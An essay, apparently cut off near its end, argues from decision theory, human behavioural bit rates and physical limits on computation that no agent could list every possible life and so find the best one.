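# Why no agent can compute the best possible life, and what that means for rational agency

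## What choosing the best possible life would involve

Decision theory studies how an agent (a person, a firm, a machine) ought to choose when it cannot be sure what will follow from its choice. By its usual standard, a perfectly rational agent always takes the action that maximises expected utility given what it knows, with no allowance for the time and computation needed to work out which action that is. In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) applies this standard to a whole life, so that a perfectly rational entity maximises the expected satisfaction of its preferences over all the future lives it could choose to lead. He argues that nobody comes close, because a lifetime involves about twenty trillion commands to the muscles, and no conceivable machine could go through the possible combinations. Even in a year, a computer as fast as physics allows could list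 all the possible sequences of English words only up to a length of eleven words.

In this argument, a life is one complete course of an agent's actions, together with what happens to the agent, from now until its end. Understanding what choosing the best life would involve requires a few ideas from decision theory, most of which can be illustrated with examples from a kitchen.

### Preference, utility and expected utility

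An agent's preferences rank outcomes: it prefers one to another or is indifferent between them. Russell allows preferences about anything, including whole futures and other people's lives, so "satisfaction" does not mean a pleasant feeling. Someone who wants only to reduce the suffering of others, and lives in self-denial to do so, is satisfying her preferences. To support the claim that people can rank whole lives, he imagines a person who watches films of two possible futures and says which she would rather have.

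Utility is a number representing how much an agent wants an outcome. It differs from money, as Russell shows with two bets. The first pays $10,000,000 for certain. The second has a 1 percent chance of paying $1,000,000,100 and otherwise pays nothing, so its average payout is one dollar higher. Almost everyone takes the first. When Russell asked his graduate students how likely the billion would have to be before they gave up the ten million, they answered about 50 percent. If winning nothing counts as zero, that answer makes a billion dollars worth about twice as much to them as ten million, and a 1 percent chance of it worth about a fiftieth of the sure prize. The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli introduced the idea of utility in the eighteenth century. In the twentieth, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, such as preferring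 A to C whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, then its choices maximise the expected value of some utility function.

The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities it might lead to, each weighted by its probability:

EU(act) = P(state 1) × u(act, state 1) + P(state 2) × u(act, state 2) + …

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), the statistician Leonard Savage describes a cook making an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and the cook must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. Savage lists the consequences, and the numbers in brackets are the cook's utilities, which are assumed here.

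| Act | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet (10) | no omelet, five good eggs lost (0) |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash (9) | five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash (7) |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg lost (7) | five-egg omelet (8) |

If the cook thinks the egg is good with probability 0.9, the bowl has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.0, compared with 8.8 for the saucer and 7.1 for the bin. If the probability is 0.8, the saucer is better than the bowl, with an expected utility of 8.6 against 8.0. The calculation is easy because there are only three acts and two states.

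### Action sequences and policies

If the omelet is ruined, the cook has to decide what the family will eat instead, and the table seems to leave that decision out. Savage replies that the list of acts was too short. Instead of "break it into the bowl", it should include "break it into the bowl, and in case of disaster have toast", "break it into the bowl, and in case of disaster take the family to a restaurant", and so on. The apparent chain of decisions then becomes a single decision between plans.

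Such a plan is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every history of observations the agent might have. *Sequential Decisions*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, gives "always bring the umbrella" and "bring the umbrella only if the forecast is rainy" as examples. An action sequence, by contrast, is a fixed list of actions that does not depend on what the agent observes. According to Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, a system can look for the best action sequence in environments where every action has one predictable result, but it has to learn a policy where chance plays a part.

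The difference in number is large even in a very simple life. Suppose a student has three years ahead of her and either works or studies in each. At the end of each of the first two years, she learns whether the firm in her town will be hiring the next year. With two actions at each of three steps, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 action sequences.

A policy needs more entries than an action sequence. It needs one for the first year, when she has observed nothing, and two for the second, one for each possible piece of news. For the third year it needs four, since she may have heard yes and yes, yes and no, no and yes, or no and no. Her own earlier actions need no separate entries, because the policy already fixes them. With two possible actions for each of the seven entries, there are 2⁷ = 128 policies. In eight of these, the action in each year doesn't depend on the news, and those are the eight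 action sequences.

The other 120 are worth having. Suppose that work is worth 5 to the student in the first year and study is worth 4 in any year. In each later year, work is worth 10 if the firm is hiring and 0 if it is not, with even odds. The best fixed list is to work in all three years, for an expected total of 5 + 5 + 5 = 15. The best policy is to work in the first year and then, in each later year, work if the firm is hiring and study if it is not, for an expected total of 5 + 7 + 7 = 19. Real choosers are always in the student's position, because they will learn things later that they cannot learn now, and a plan that ignores those things will do worse on average. *Expected Utility of a Policy*, from the same textbook, therefore says that a rational agent should adopt the policy with the highest expected utility.

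Strictly speaking, then, an agent chooses a policy, not a life. The student's three years can unfold in 32 ways, counting her actions and the news she receives. Each policy leaves four of these possible, and the news, which she doesn't control, determines which one she lives. This is the most natural way to read Russell when he writes of the lives an agent "could choose to lead".

The most obvious way to find the best policy is enumeration, which means listing every option and comparing them all. This fails because of combinatorial explosion, in which each added choice multiplies the possibilities. Russell's example is a trucking company with a hundred trucks on American roads. There are about ten million intersections where each truck could be, so the hundred trucks together have ten million to the hundredth power, or 10⁷⁰⁰, possible positions. The number of policies grows even faster, because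 each further step multiplies the histories and each added history doubles the number of policies. If the student's life had five steps instead of three, she would have 32 action sequences and about 2.1 billion policies. With ten steps, she would have 1,024 action sequences, and the number of policies would be 308 digits long.

The definition of perfect rationality doesn't require listing every policy, though. Russell distinguishes choosing the rational action from choosing it by calculating expected utilities. A cyclist without brakes who must hit one of two concrete walls, one at ten miles per hour and the other at twenty, correctly picks the slower crash without calculating anything. The student doesn't need to write out 128 policies either. Her choice each year doesn't affect the next year's prospects, so she can make the choices one at a time, but few choices in an actual life are this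 independent.

### Savage's two proverbs

Savage saw that his way of describing decisions leads to choosing a whole policy in advance, an approach he summed up with the proverb "Look before you leap." He contrasted it with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it," which stands for leaving each decision until it arises. He found some truth in both. He thought people should plan ahead as long as planning doesn't take too much time or too many other resources, but that countless decisions aren't worth working through unless they arise.

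Following the first proverb to its limit would mean picturing every possible policy for the rest of one's life in the smallest detail, comparing them across all the states the world might be in, and choosing one now. Savage calls this "utterly ridiculous" because the task is nothing like anything human beings can do, not because a person might regret his plan if things turned out differently. He adds that even with the possibilities cut down as far as is reasonable, people cannot plan a picnic or play a game of chess this way.

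Even so, he keeps "look before you leap" as the subject of his book. To cross a bridge when one comes to it, he argues, is to confine one's attention artificially to a world so small that one can look before leaping inside it. Such a small world leaves out most of the distinctions that matter to a life as a whole. In the idealisation behind the theory, a person has a single decision to make, namely how to live, and the decisions people actually face are pieces they have cut from it. (This does not require newborn babies to choose a lifelong policy. The choice covers life from the present on, for anyone mature enough to make it.)

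His example is a man called Jones deciding whether to spend a thousand dollars on a sedan, spend it on a convertible, or keep the money. The simplest analysis treats these as three sure enjoyments. But the convertible is worth its fragility only if Jones gets his long holiday somewhere warm, a family illness would make him wish he had the cash, and inflation would make him glad he had spent it. The outcomes treated as settled in the small world are therefore gambles in the large world.

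Savage also derives a formula from which it follows that a small world can mislead while looking perfectly orderly from inside. Suppose that somebody tries to read off Jones's probabilities from his bets, with a convertible as the prize and no car as the alternative. For an event B, the bets will suggest the probability

Q(B) = P(B) × E(gain from the car, given B) / E(gain from the car),

where P(B) is the probability Jones really assigns to B. The two agree only if the car adds as much to his life when B happens as it does on average. Let B be a warm summer, with a real probability of one half, and let the convertible be worth 3 units to Jones in a warm summer and 1 in a cool one, hence 2 on average. Then Q(B) = 0.5 × 3 / 2 = 0.75. Jones's bets are consistent with one another, and they look like the bets of a man who thinks a warm summer three times as likely as a cool one. To detect the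 error, one has to consult the larger world, which is the labour that the small one should have saved. Savage admits that he has no complete rule for picking small worlds. He leaves it to judgment and experience, and observes that people agree about it fairly well in practice.

*Making decisions in large worlds* calls a world small if it is always feasible to look before leaping, and large if it contains bridges one cannot cross in advance. It credits Savage with the view that his version of expected utility theory is valid only in small worlds, and it argues that large worlds require a different approach. Savage's son, in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), also takes his father to have limited the method to small worlds. Savage's book seems to support a narrower reading. He says that the whole-life decision is beyond human powers, which does not imply that expected utility would rank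 the options wrongly if somebody could make it. And although he talks of that larger decision "tongue in cheek", he still judges a small world by whether its probabilities and utilities match those of the large one.

### Three obstacles to choosing well

People choose badly for several reasons, and being unable to work out the answer is easily confused with the others. Russell imagines Alice, who is about to leave school and whose careers adviser offers her a choice between becoming a librarian and becoming a coal miner. She can reasonably say that she does not know which she prefers. She does not know whether the local mine has a future, which is ignorance of the facts. She may not know whether she would mind coal dust more than book dust, which is ignorance of her own tastes. She also struggles to work out how she would make the best of either career, which is a failure to compute.

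Different remedies help with each. Alice can ask about the mine. Russell reports that he has never eaten durian, a fruit that some people adore and others compare to sewage. He could find out whether he likes it by tasting it, but not by thinking about it. A Go player comparing two positions can see everything relevant on the board, but she still cannot say which she prefers, because the consequences of each extend further than she can follow.

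Expected utility theory handles ignorance of the facts well, because it assigns probabilities to the possibilities. It can treat ignorance of one's own tastes in much the same way. If Savage's cook is unsure whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelet, he counts four states of the world instead of two. Someone who is unsure about durian can likewise count "I like it" and "I hate it" as states.

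The failure to compute is harder to fit into the theory, because the theory assumes that it never happens. Savage's ideal person is logical, and he points out in a footnote that such a person cannot be uncertain about any decidable mathematical proposition, meaning one that logic can settle. He lists the decimal expansion of π among the things somebody might be unsure of, but calls the example slightly anomalous, since the person could in principle work it out by thinking hard enough. He doubted that a formal theory of probability could cover mathematical conjectures, though he notes that the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti was more hopeful. A note in the later edition mentions Ian Hacking's 1967 argument that a formal theory might include mathematical uncertainty.

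The student's choice among her 128 policies poses a mathematical question of this kind. The answer follows by arithmetic from the odds and her utilities, and Savage's ideal person would already know it. The answer for an entire life would follow in the same way, if somebody could supply the odds and utilities of that life. A human being who had them all, with nothing left to find out about mines or durian, would still have to do the arithmetic. Russell's twenty trillion commands belong to this part of the problem.

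## How many choices a lifetime contains

Russell calculates that the brain could send the muscles up to twenty trillion commands in a lifetime. The human body has about six hundred muscles, and the brain can send each of them a new command roughly every tenth of a second. That makes 6,000 commands a second, about twenty million an hour and two hundred billion a year. He calls the lifetime total a theoretical maximum, and it assumes a person who lives for a century and never sleeps. Eighty years of sixteen-hour days would give about ten trillion.

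To count the possible lives, suppose that each command has only two settings, on and off. Each command then doubles the number of possible action sequences, so twenty trillion commands allow 2 to the power of twenty trillion sequences, or about 10^(6×10¹²). Written out, that number would have six trillion digits and fill about two billion pages.

### Differences that matter to nobody

Muscles can pull gently or hard. If each command had ten settings instead of two, the number of sequences would rise to 10^(2×10¹³). But muscles don't act independently, which lowers the number. Counting joint positions instead of muscle commands roughly allows for this. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants and so has a commercial interest in such figures, takes 14 major joint groups, gives each ten possible positions, and samples them ten times a second. Describing a person's posture then takes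 about 465 bits a second, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice between equally likely answers. Russell's muscles, switched on or off, would need 6,000. The joint count is also crude, because it leaves out the fingers and face and includes postures that no body can adopt.

A more serious difficulty is that most of these sequences differ in ways nobody cares about. The vast majority consist of uncoordinated muscle firings that would leave the person twitching on the floor. Even sensible behaviour has countless variants that are equally good. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, ask whether an observer should measure the scratching of a toe in microns or in centimetres. A finer measurement distinguishes more actions, so the number of possible lives has no definite value until somebody specifies which differences count.

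### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister settle which differences count by considering people who have a specific task to do. If a typist is copying a manuscript, it matters which key she strikes, but it doesn't matter whether she holds it down for 91 or 92 milliseconds. They then ask how uncertain an observer would be about what she will do in the next second. The measure of this uncertainty is the entropy of her actions,

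H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a),

where p(a) is the probability of each action she might take. With 1,024 equally likely actions, the entropy is 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Some of the variation may be error, so they subtract the uncertainty that would remain if the observer knew the whole context C, meaning the task and everything the person has done so far:

I = H(A) − H(A|C).

For a typist who makes no mistakes, the second term is zero. An advanced typist types 120 words a minute, which at five characters a word is ten keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so her rate is about 10 bits a second. Meister puts this more simply in The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, saying that she could produce roughly a thousand different strings of letters in the next second.

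Her fingers may be holding her back. To test this, Zheng and Meister look at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded, who study the cube before they start turning it. Tommy Cherry set a record of 12.78 seconds, including about 5.5 seconds of inspection. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits a second, with hardly any movement to slow him down.

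The other activities in their survey range from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to 30–50 for recognising objects. They estimate speech at 13 bits a second from the number of words in a comfortably paced talk, while an analysis of recordings in 17 languages gives 39. They consider 39 an overestimate because it ignores much of the redundancy in language.

At 10 bits a second, eighty years of sixteen-hour days come to about 1.7×10¹⁰ bits, enough to distinguish about 10^(5×10⁹) lives. That number has five billion digits instead of six trillion. Russell's example of routine speech, "OK, let me check my calendar and get back to you," shows the gap. Spoken at 160 words a minute, the sentence lasts about four seconds, long enough for some 24,000 muscle commands, but by Zheng and Meister's estimate it carries about 55 bits.

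### Objections to the low figure

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover after tripping. Including them, he said, would give "a vastly higher bit rate", but he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks and memories. In an interview with Neith, *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, Meister grants that the survey covers mostly conscious processing. He says much faster unconscious processing is possible in principle, but he knows of no demonstrated case.

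The two sides may be counting different things. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that a skilled cube solver makes only a few high-level decisions a second, such as which face to turn next. Each turn also requires a steady grip, coordinated muscles and constant small corrections by touch, but these all serve the same decision, and Zheng and Meister's method doesn't count them separately. Leaving them out seems mostly right for comparing lives, because a person who trips cares a great deal about not falling but rarely about which of many slightly different movements keeps her upright.

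The rate is also probably not constant. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, argue that earlier studies found a fixed rate because they used simple tasks with a few separate options. They studied continuous tracking, in which people move to follow a target, and separated the predictable part of the response from the error corrections. The information in the corrections rose with the difficulty of the task.

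The figure is also a poor count of the lives open to somebody, because entropy gives little weight to unlikely actions. A typist is free to type gibberish, and with 26 letters and a space to choose from, each keystroke could carry up to log₂ 27, or about 4.75, bits. It carries only about one because she almost never types gibberish. The 10 bits therefore measure the variety in what people do, but a theory of choice has to cover everything they could do, and the best life might be one that hardly anybody would think of leading. For this reason 10^(5×10⁹) is too low, though it is too high in another respect, because Zheng and Meister think people need the full 10 bits a second only in the most demanding situations.

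### Words and decisions

A coarser count can start from what people say. *Are Women Really More Talkative Than Men?* (Mehl, Vazire and colleagues, 2007) estimates that 396 students spoke about 16,000 words a day, based on recorders they carried that switched on briefly every few minutes. *Are Women Really (Not) More Talkative Than Men?* (Tidwell, Danvers and colleagues, 2025) repeats the work with 2,197 people and reports an average nearer 13,000, with individuals ranging from under 100 to over 120,000. At five bits a word, 13,000 words a day for eighty years still allow about 10^(6×10⁸) different lifetimes of talk.

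Deliberate choices are harder to count. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) varied how uncertain a stimulus was and how long people saw it. From people's accuracy, they estimated that cognitive control, the process that selects what reaches conscious attention, has a capacity of 3 to 4 bits per second. This is a limit on how fast people can select, and it doesn't measure how many decisions they make.

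The most popular estimate of how many decisions a person makes is 35,000 a day, or one every 1.6 seconds of a sixteen-hour day. People often cite a 2015 article that Joel Hoomans wrote for Roberts Wesleyan College, but he was repeating a figure already in circulation, and there seems to be no published count behind it. One could reach such numbers by defining a decision loosely enough. Zheng and Meister cite research that divides making tea into 45 brief subtasks, and they think people perform thousands of these "microtasks" a day, though few people would call each one a decision.

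To make 35,000 seem more plausible, Hoomans mentions that people make more than 200 decisions a day about food alone. That figure does come from a study, *Mindless Eating* (2007), in which Brian Wansink and Jeffery Sobal asked 139 people how many decisions they made each day about food and drink. The average answer was 14.4. They then asked how many decisions went into a typical meal in each of several categories, such as when, what, how much and with whom to eat, and multiplied the answers by the number of meals, snacks and drinks to get 226.7. They concluded that people were unaware of most of their food decisions.

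Maria Almudena Claassen and colleagues (2025) reject that conclusion in *Appetite*. People tend to give higher totals when a general question is broken into several specific ones, an effect psychologists call subadditivity, and this could produce the gap without any hidden decisions. As in the example of scratching a toe, a meal seems to contain more decisions when the questions divide it more finely.

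The table converts these counts into numbers of possible lives, treating each decision as a yes-or-no choice. The first row uses Russell's own total. The other rows assume a life of eighty years and, where the count is per second, sixteen waking hours a day.

| What is counted | Bits in a lifetime | Possible lives |
|---|---|---|
| Muscle commands, on or off (Russell) | 2×10¹³ | 10^(6×10¹²) |
| Positions of 14 joint groups (Paradromics) | 8×10¹¹ | 10^(2×10¹¹) |
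| Behaviour at 10 bits a second (Zheng and Meister) | 1.7×10¹⁰ | 10^(5×10⁹) |
| Cognitive control at 3 bits a second (Wu and colleagues) | 5×10⁹ | 10^(1.5×10⁹) |
| 13,000 words a day | 1.9×10⁹ | 10^(6×10⁸) |
| 35,000 decisions a day | 1.0×10⁹ | 10^(3×10⁸) |
| 226.7 food decisions a day | 6.6×10⁶ | 10^(2×10⁶) |
| 14.4 food decisions a day | 4.2×10⁵ | 10^(1.3×10⁵) |
| One decision a day | 29,220 | 10⁸⁸⁰⁰ |

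The last row is deliberately far too low, because it describes someone who makes one yes-or-no decision a day and has no other choices. After about nineteen months, she would still have more possible lives than there are positions on a Go board, which number more than 10¹⁷⁰. This counts only sequences of actions. If she also received one piece of yes-or-no news between each decision and the next, like the student choosing between work and study, the number of policies open to her over her lifetime would have about 10⁸⁸⁰⁰ digits.

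The exponent in the first row is about 700 million times the exponent in the last. That would be an enormous disagreement to anyone studying the brain, but it doesn't affect Russell's argument, because even 10⁸⁸⁰⁰ lives are far more than any computer could list. Choices would have to be much rarer for a computer to list every possible life. A person who made one yes-or-no choice a year for eighty years would have about 10²⁴ possible lives, which a large computer could conceivably list. One choice a month would give her about 10²⁸⁹, which is again far too many.

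## What the fastest possible computer could list in a year

How many possibilities a computer can list in a year depends on its speed, and the fastest machine of any given year is soon overtaken. Russell therefore uses a limit that follows from the laws of physics and should hold for every future machine too. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Seth Lloyd of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asks what a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre could do if only the laws of physics limited it. He calls this imaginary machine the ultimate laptop.

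### How energy limits speed

A computer works by changing the states of its parts. To turn a 0 into a 1, some part of it has to move from one physical state to another that a measurement could reliably tell apart from the first. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for this. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), prove that a system needs at least

t = πħ/2E,

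where E is its average energy above the lowest energy it can have, and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.0545×10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds.

The proof is short. A quantum state is a combination of components, each with a definite energy Eₙ and a weight pₙ, and the weights add up to 1. As time passes, each component turns like the hand of a clock, at a speed proportional to its energy. The overlap between the state at the start and the state at time t is

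S(t) = Σ pₙ [cos(Eₙt/ħ) − i sin(Eₙt/ħ)].

The overlap starts at 1 and has to fall to 0 before a measurement can reliably distinguish the two states. For any x of zero or more, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Applying this to every component and taking the weighted average gives

Re S ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ + (2/π) Im S,

where Re S and Im S are the real and imaginary parts of S. When S is 0, both parts are 0, so 2Et/πħ must be at least 1, and t must be at least πħ/2E.

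Lloyd counts each such change as one elementary logical operation, so a computer with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ of them a second. The most energy that a kilogram can supply is mc², or 8.9874×10¹⁶ joules, which gives

2 × 8.9874×10¹⁶ / (π × 1.0545×10⁻³⁴) = 5.4258×10⁵⁰ operations a second.

Splitting the work among many processors doesn't raise this total, because a million processors sharing the energy would each run at a millionth of the speed of one processor using all of it. Compressing the kilogram into a black hole doesn't raise it either.

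Memory is also limited, because a system with N distinguishable states can hold only log₂ N bits. Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of matter in a litre can hold 2.13×10³¹ bits, treating the whole kilogram as radiation at about 590 million degrees. He leaves out several kinds of particle, but they would make little difference, since even 10,000 times as many kinds would raise the figure only tenfold.

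### How far real machines fall short

Lloyd assumes that the computer can use all of its mass as energy for computing and that its operator has complete control over its physical state. He compares the contents of its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Removing the machine's errors also produces heat. Even if it made fewer than one error in ten billion operations, it would need about 4×10²⁶ watts of power, slightly more than the Sun's output. Lloyd says there is no guarantee that anyone will ever reach these limits. He estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter storing one bit on each atomic nucleus could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second.

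LineShine, in Shenzhen, is the fastest machine on the November 2026 list from TOP500 (2026), which ranks the world's supercomputers twice a year. It performs 2.198×10¹⁸ calculations a second and draws 42.22 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*. The ultimate laptop would be about 2.5×10³² times as fast. This ratio somewhat overstates the laptop's advantage, because each of LineShine's calculations is an operation on 16-digit numbers that takes thousands of elementary logical steps. If each takes ten thousand, the laptop is still about 2.5×10²⁸ times as fast.

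*Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) restates Lloyd's bound and notes that biological information processing also runs much more slowly than the bound allows, except in photosynthesis.

A more basic objection is that energy may not limit speed at all. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, accepts that moving between distinguishable states takes a minimum time but denies that every operation requires such a move. He describes quantum computers that carry out any number of operations while passing through only about three fully distinguishable states. Such a machine's progress through its program is spread out like a broad wave, so the timing of each operation is very uncertain. The timings are correlated, however, so the operations still happen in the right order. The number of operations per second per unit of energy can then grow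 without limit.

Jordan thinks that other facts about physics would probably restore a limit on computing speed, such as how densely a machine can pack its bits and how fast signals can travel between them. A rough calculation suggests that this limit would be close to Lloyd's. If 2.13×10³¹ bits fill a litre, neighbouring bits are about 3.6×10⁻¹² metres apart, and light takes 1.2×10⁻²⁰ seconds to cross the gap. If each bit can take part in one operation in that time, the machine performs about 2×10⁵¹ operations a second, three or four times Lloyd's figure. The calculation isn't a fully independent check, because Lloyd's estimate of the density depends on the energy.

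### Eleven words

A year has about 3.16×10⁷ seconds, so the ultimate laptop could perform 1.7×10⁵⁸ operations in that time. Suppose that it needs only one operation for each sequence of words. With a vocabulary of V words, there are Vⁿ sequences of n words, because any word can stand in any position. The laptop can therefore finish every length n for which

Vⁿ ≤ 1.7×10⁵⁸.

Russell doesn't specify a vocabulary size, but his answer of eleven words is correct for any vocabulary of between about 71,000 and 197,000 words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, the laptop would list all 10⁵⁵ eleven-word sequences in about five hours. Listing the twelve-word sequences would take 58 years, and the thirteen-word sequences nearly six million.

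One operation per sequence is generous but not absurd. If the laptop writes the sequences in binary, it can order them so that flipping a single bit turns each into the next. Judging them would take longer. If it spent a million operations on each, the longest sequences it could cover in a year would be one or two words shorter. Its memory could hold all the sequences of five words but not all those of six, so it would have to keep only the best sequence so far.

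Margolus and Levitin also show that a system passing through a long series of distinguishable states can change state only half as often as one alternating between two. A machine working through a list may have to run at this lower speed, but that moves the range of vocabularies only slightly, to between 67,000 and 185,000.

The table gives the longest sequences that various machines could finish. A very large dictionary has about 170,000 words, while one adult knows closer to 20,000. The last row uses the calculation in Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002) that all the matter in the universe can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang.

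| Computer and running time | Operations | Words, from a vocabulary of 20,000 | Words, from a vocabulary of 170,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine, one year | 7×10²⁵ | 6 | 4 |
| A kilogram of ordinary matter, one year | 3×10⁴⁷ | 11 | 9 |
| Ultimate laptop, one year | 1.7×10⁵⁸ | 13 | 11 |
| Earth-mass computer at the same limit, 13.8 billion years | 1.4×10⁹³ | 21 | 17 |
| The whole universe, since the Big Bang | 10¹²⁰ | 27 | 22 |

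Replacing the fastest supercomputer with the ultimate laptop lengthens the sequences that could be listed in a year by only seven words, because each extra word multiplies the work by the size of the vocabulary. For the same reason, the doubts about Lloyd's limit hardly matter. If the true limit were a trillion times higher, the laptop could list sequences only two words longer.

Russell says the task could be a warm-up for Jorge Luis Borges's Library of Babel. This fictional library contains every possible 410-page book written with 25 symbols, about 10^1,834,097 volumes.

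### From words to choices

Because 1.7×10⁵⁸ is slightly more than 2¹⁹³, the ultimate laptop could list every way of making 193 yes-or-no decisions in a row. That covers a little over six months for someone who makes one such decision a day and no others.

Someone who moves normally uses 6,000 muscle commands a second, so 193 commands cover only about a thirtieth of a second. The laptop couldn't even list everything a body might do in a tenth of a second, when each of 600 muscles receives one command to switch on or off. Those commands have 2⁶⁰⁰ combinations, or about 4×10¹⁸⁰, far more than the whole universe could have listed. At the 10 bits a second that Zheng and Meister estimate for human behaviour, 193 bits last 19 seconds.

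All of these are action sequences. The computer would reach its limit at far fewer steps if it listed policies instead. The student who hears each year whether the local firm will be hiring has 2⁷ policies for three steps and 2 to the power of (2ⁿ − 1) for n steps.

With seven steps there are 2¹²⁷ policies, or about 1.7×10³⁸, which the laptop could list in a fraction of a second. With eight steps there are 2²⁵⁵, or about 5.8×10⁷⁶, and listing them would take more than 10¹⁸ years. The universe's 10¹²⁰ operations would be enough to list the policies for eight steps but not for nine.

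### Two ways to search further

Most sequences of eleven words are nonsense, so a machine might list only plausible English. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, measured how much this would shorten the list. He asked people to guess a passage one letter at a time and recorded how many guesses they needed. He concluded that when they knew the preceding hundred letters, the next one carried between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information.

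At one bit per letter, there are about 2¹⁹³ plausible passages of 193 characters. An English word takes up about five and a half characters, including the space after it, so in a year the ultimate laptop could list the plausible passages of up to about 35 words. With Shannon's range of estimates for the bits per letter, the limit is between 27 and 58 words. These figures assume that the laptop spends no time on implausible passages.

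The same restriction to plausible options would not lengthen the 19 seconds of life that the computer could list, because the rate of 10 bits a second already leaves out what people almost never do. It may also remove the best option, since a list of plausible passages would omit a brilliant sentence that no one would expect.

Another way to save work is to avoid trying the options one at a time. The computer scientist Lov Grover published a method for doing this on a quantum computer in 1996. The machine starts with all N options in a single quantum state, each with an amplitude of 1/√N. (The square of an option's amplitude is the probability that a measurement will find it.) At each step, the machine reverses the sign of the right option's amplitude, then reflects all the amplitudes about their average. This raises the right option's amplitude by about 2/√N at first, and after about (π/4)√N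 steps a measurement will almost certainly find that option. Searching a million options takes about 800 steps instead of up to a million.

Lloyd's limit applies to quantum computers too, so the ultimate laptop can still perform only 1.7×10⁵⁸ operations in a year. If each step of Grover's search took just one operation, it could search nearly 5×10¹¹⁶ options. With a vocabulary of 170,000 words, that is enough to search all sequences of 22 words, instead of 11. Finding the best option takes more steps than finding one that meets a fixed test, but the number of steps still grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of options.

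Needing only the square root of the number of tests lets the laptop search enormously more options, but it only doubles the number of yes-or-no decisions the laptop could handle. The new limit is 387 decisions, which is about a fifteenth of a second of muscle commands or 39 seconds of behaviour at 10 bits a second. For policies with two actions and two observations, the laptop could handle eight steps instead of seven. No quantum method of the same general kind can improve on the square root. Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani proved in 1997 that if a quantum computer can learn about the options only by testing them, the number of tests must grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of options.

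### Earlier arguments of the same form

In 1950, Shannon used an argument like Russell's in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*. In a typical position, a player has about 30 legal moves, so there are roughly a thousand possibilities for a move by White and a reply by Black. A typical game lasts about 40 pairs of moves, which makes about 10¹²⁰ possible games. Shannon imagined a machine that examined one game every microsecond and said that it would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. At that rate, it would actually need about 3×10¹⁰⁶ years. The ultimate laptop, at one operation per game, would need about 6×10⁶¹ years.

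Shannon also rejected the idea of a dictionary giving the right move for every possible position, which he estimated would need about 10⁴³ entries. This is far fewer than 10¹²⁰ because a vast number of different games pass through the same position. The ultimate laptop could count through 10⁴³ positions in about 20 nanoseconds, but it could not store the dictionary. Even at one bit per position, its memory would hold only about two of every trillion entries.

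In *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination* (1962), the mathematician Hans Bremermann claimed that physics prevents any system, living or artificial, from processing more than 2×10⁴⁷ bits a second for each gram of its mass. Under that limit, a computer with the mass of the Earth, running for as long as the Earth has existed, could process about 10⁹³ bits.

Lloyd notes that critics accused Bremermann of misinterpreting the uncertainty relation between energy and time, and the review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) calls the validity of his treatment largely disputed. His result has held up better than his reasoning, since it gives 2×10⁵⁰ bits a second for a kilogram and Lloyd's figure is less than three times as large.

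W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, applied this limit to brains and other complex systems in *Some Consequences of Bremermann's Limit for Information-Processing Systems* (1968). He argued that people who study such systems cannot use methods that go through every combination of the parts, so they have to look for ways to simplify. A panel of only 20 by 20 lamps, each on or off, can show 2⁴⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2.6×10¹²⁰. Bremermann's Earth-sized computer could not go through them all even if it used only one bit on each.

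In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak used the argument against the common assumption that a rational agent's beliefs are all consistent. One way to check for consistency is to write out a truth table, with a line for every combination of true and false, and look for a line on which all the beliefs are true. Each additional independent belief doubles the number of lines.

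Cherniak imagined an ideal computer that checks each line of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton. In twenty billion years, which was then an estimate of the age of the universe, it would check roughly 10⁴¹ lines. The table for 138 independent beliefs has 3.5×10⁴¹ lines, so the computer could not finish it in that time, and any adult has far more than 138 beliefs.

The ultimate laptop is much faster than Cherniak's computer. At one operation per line, it would finish his table in less than a nanosecond, but it could not check 194 beliefs in a year.

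## When a huge number of options makes a choice hard

The counts of lives and the limits on computers suggest a short argument:

1. A person could lead far more lives than any physical machine could list.
2. To find the best life, an agent has to list them all.
3. Therefore no physical agent can find the best life.

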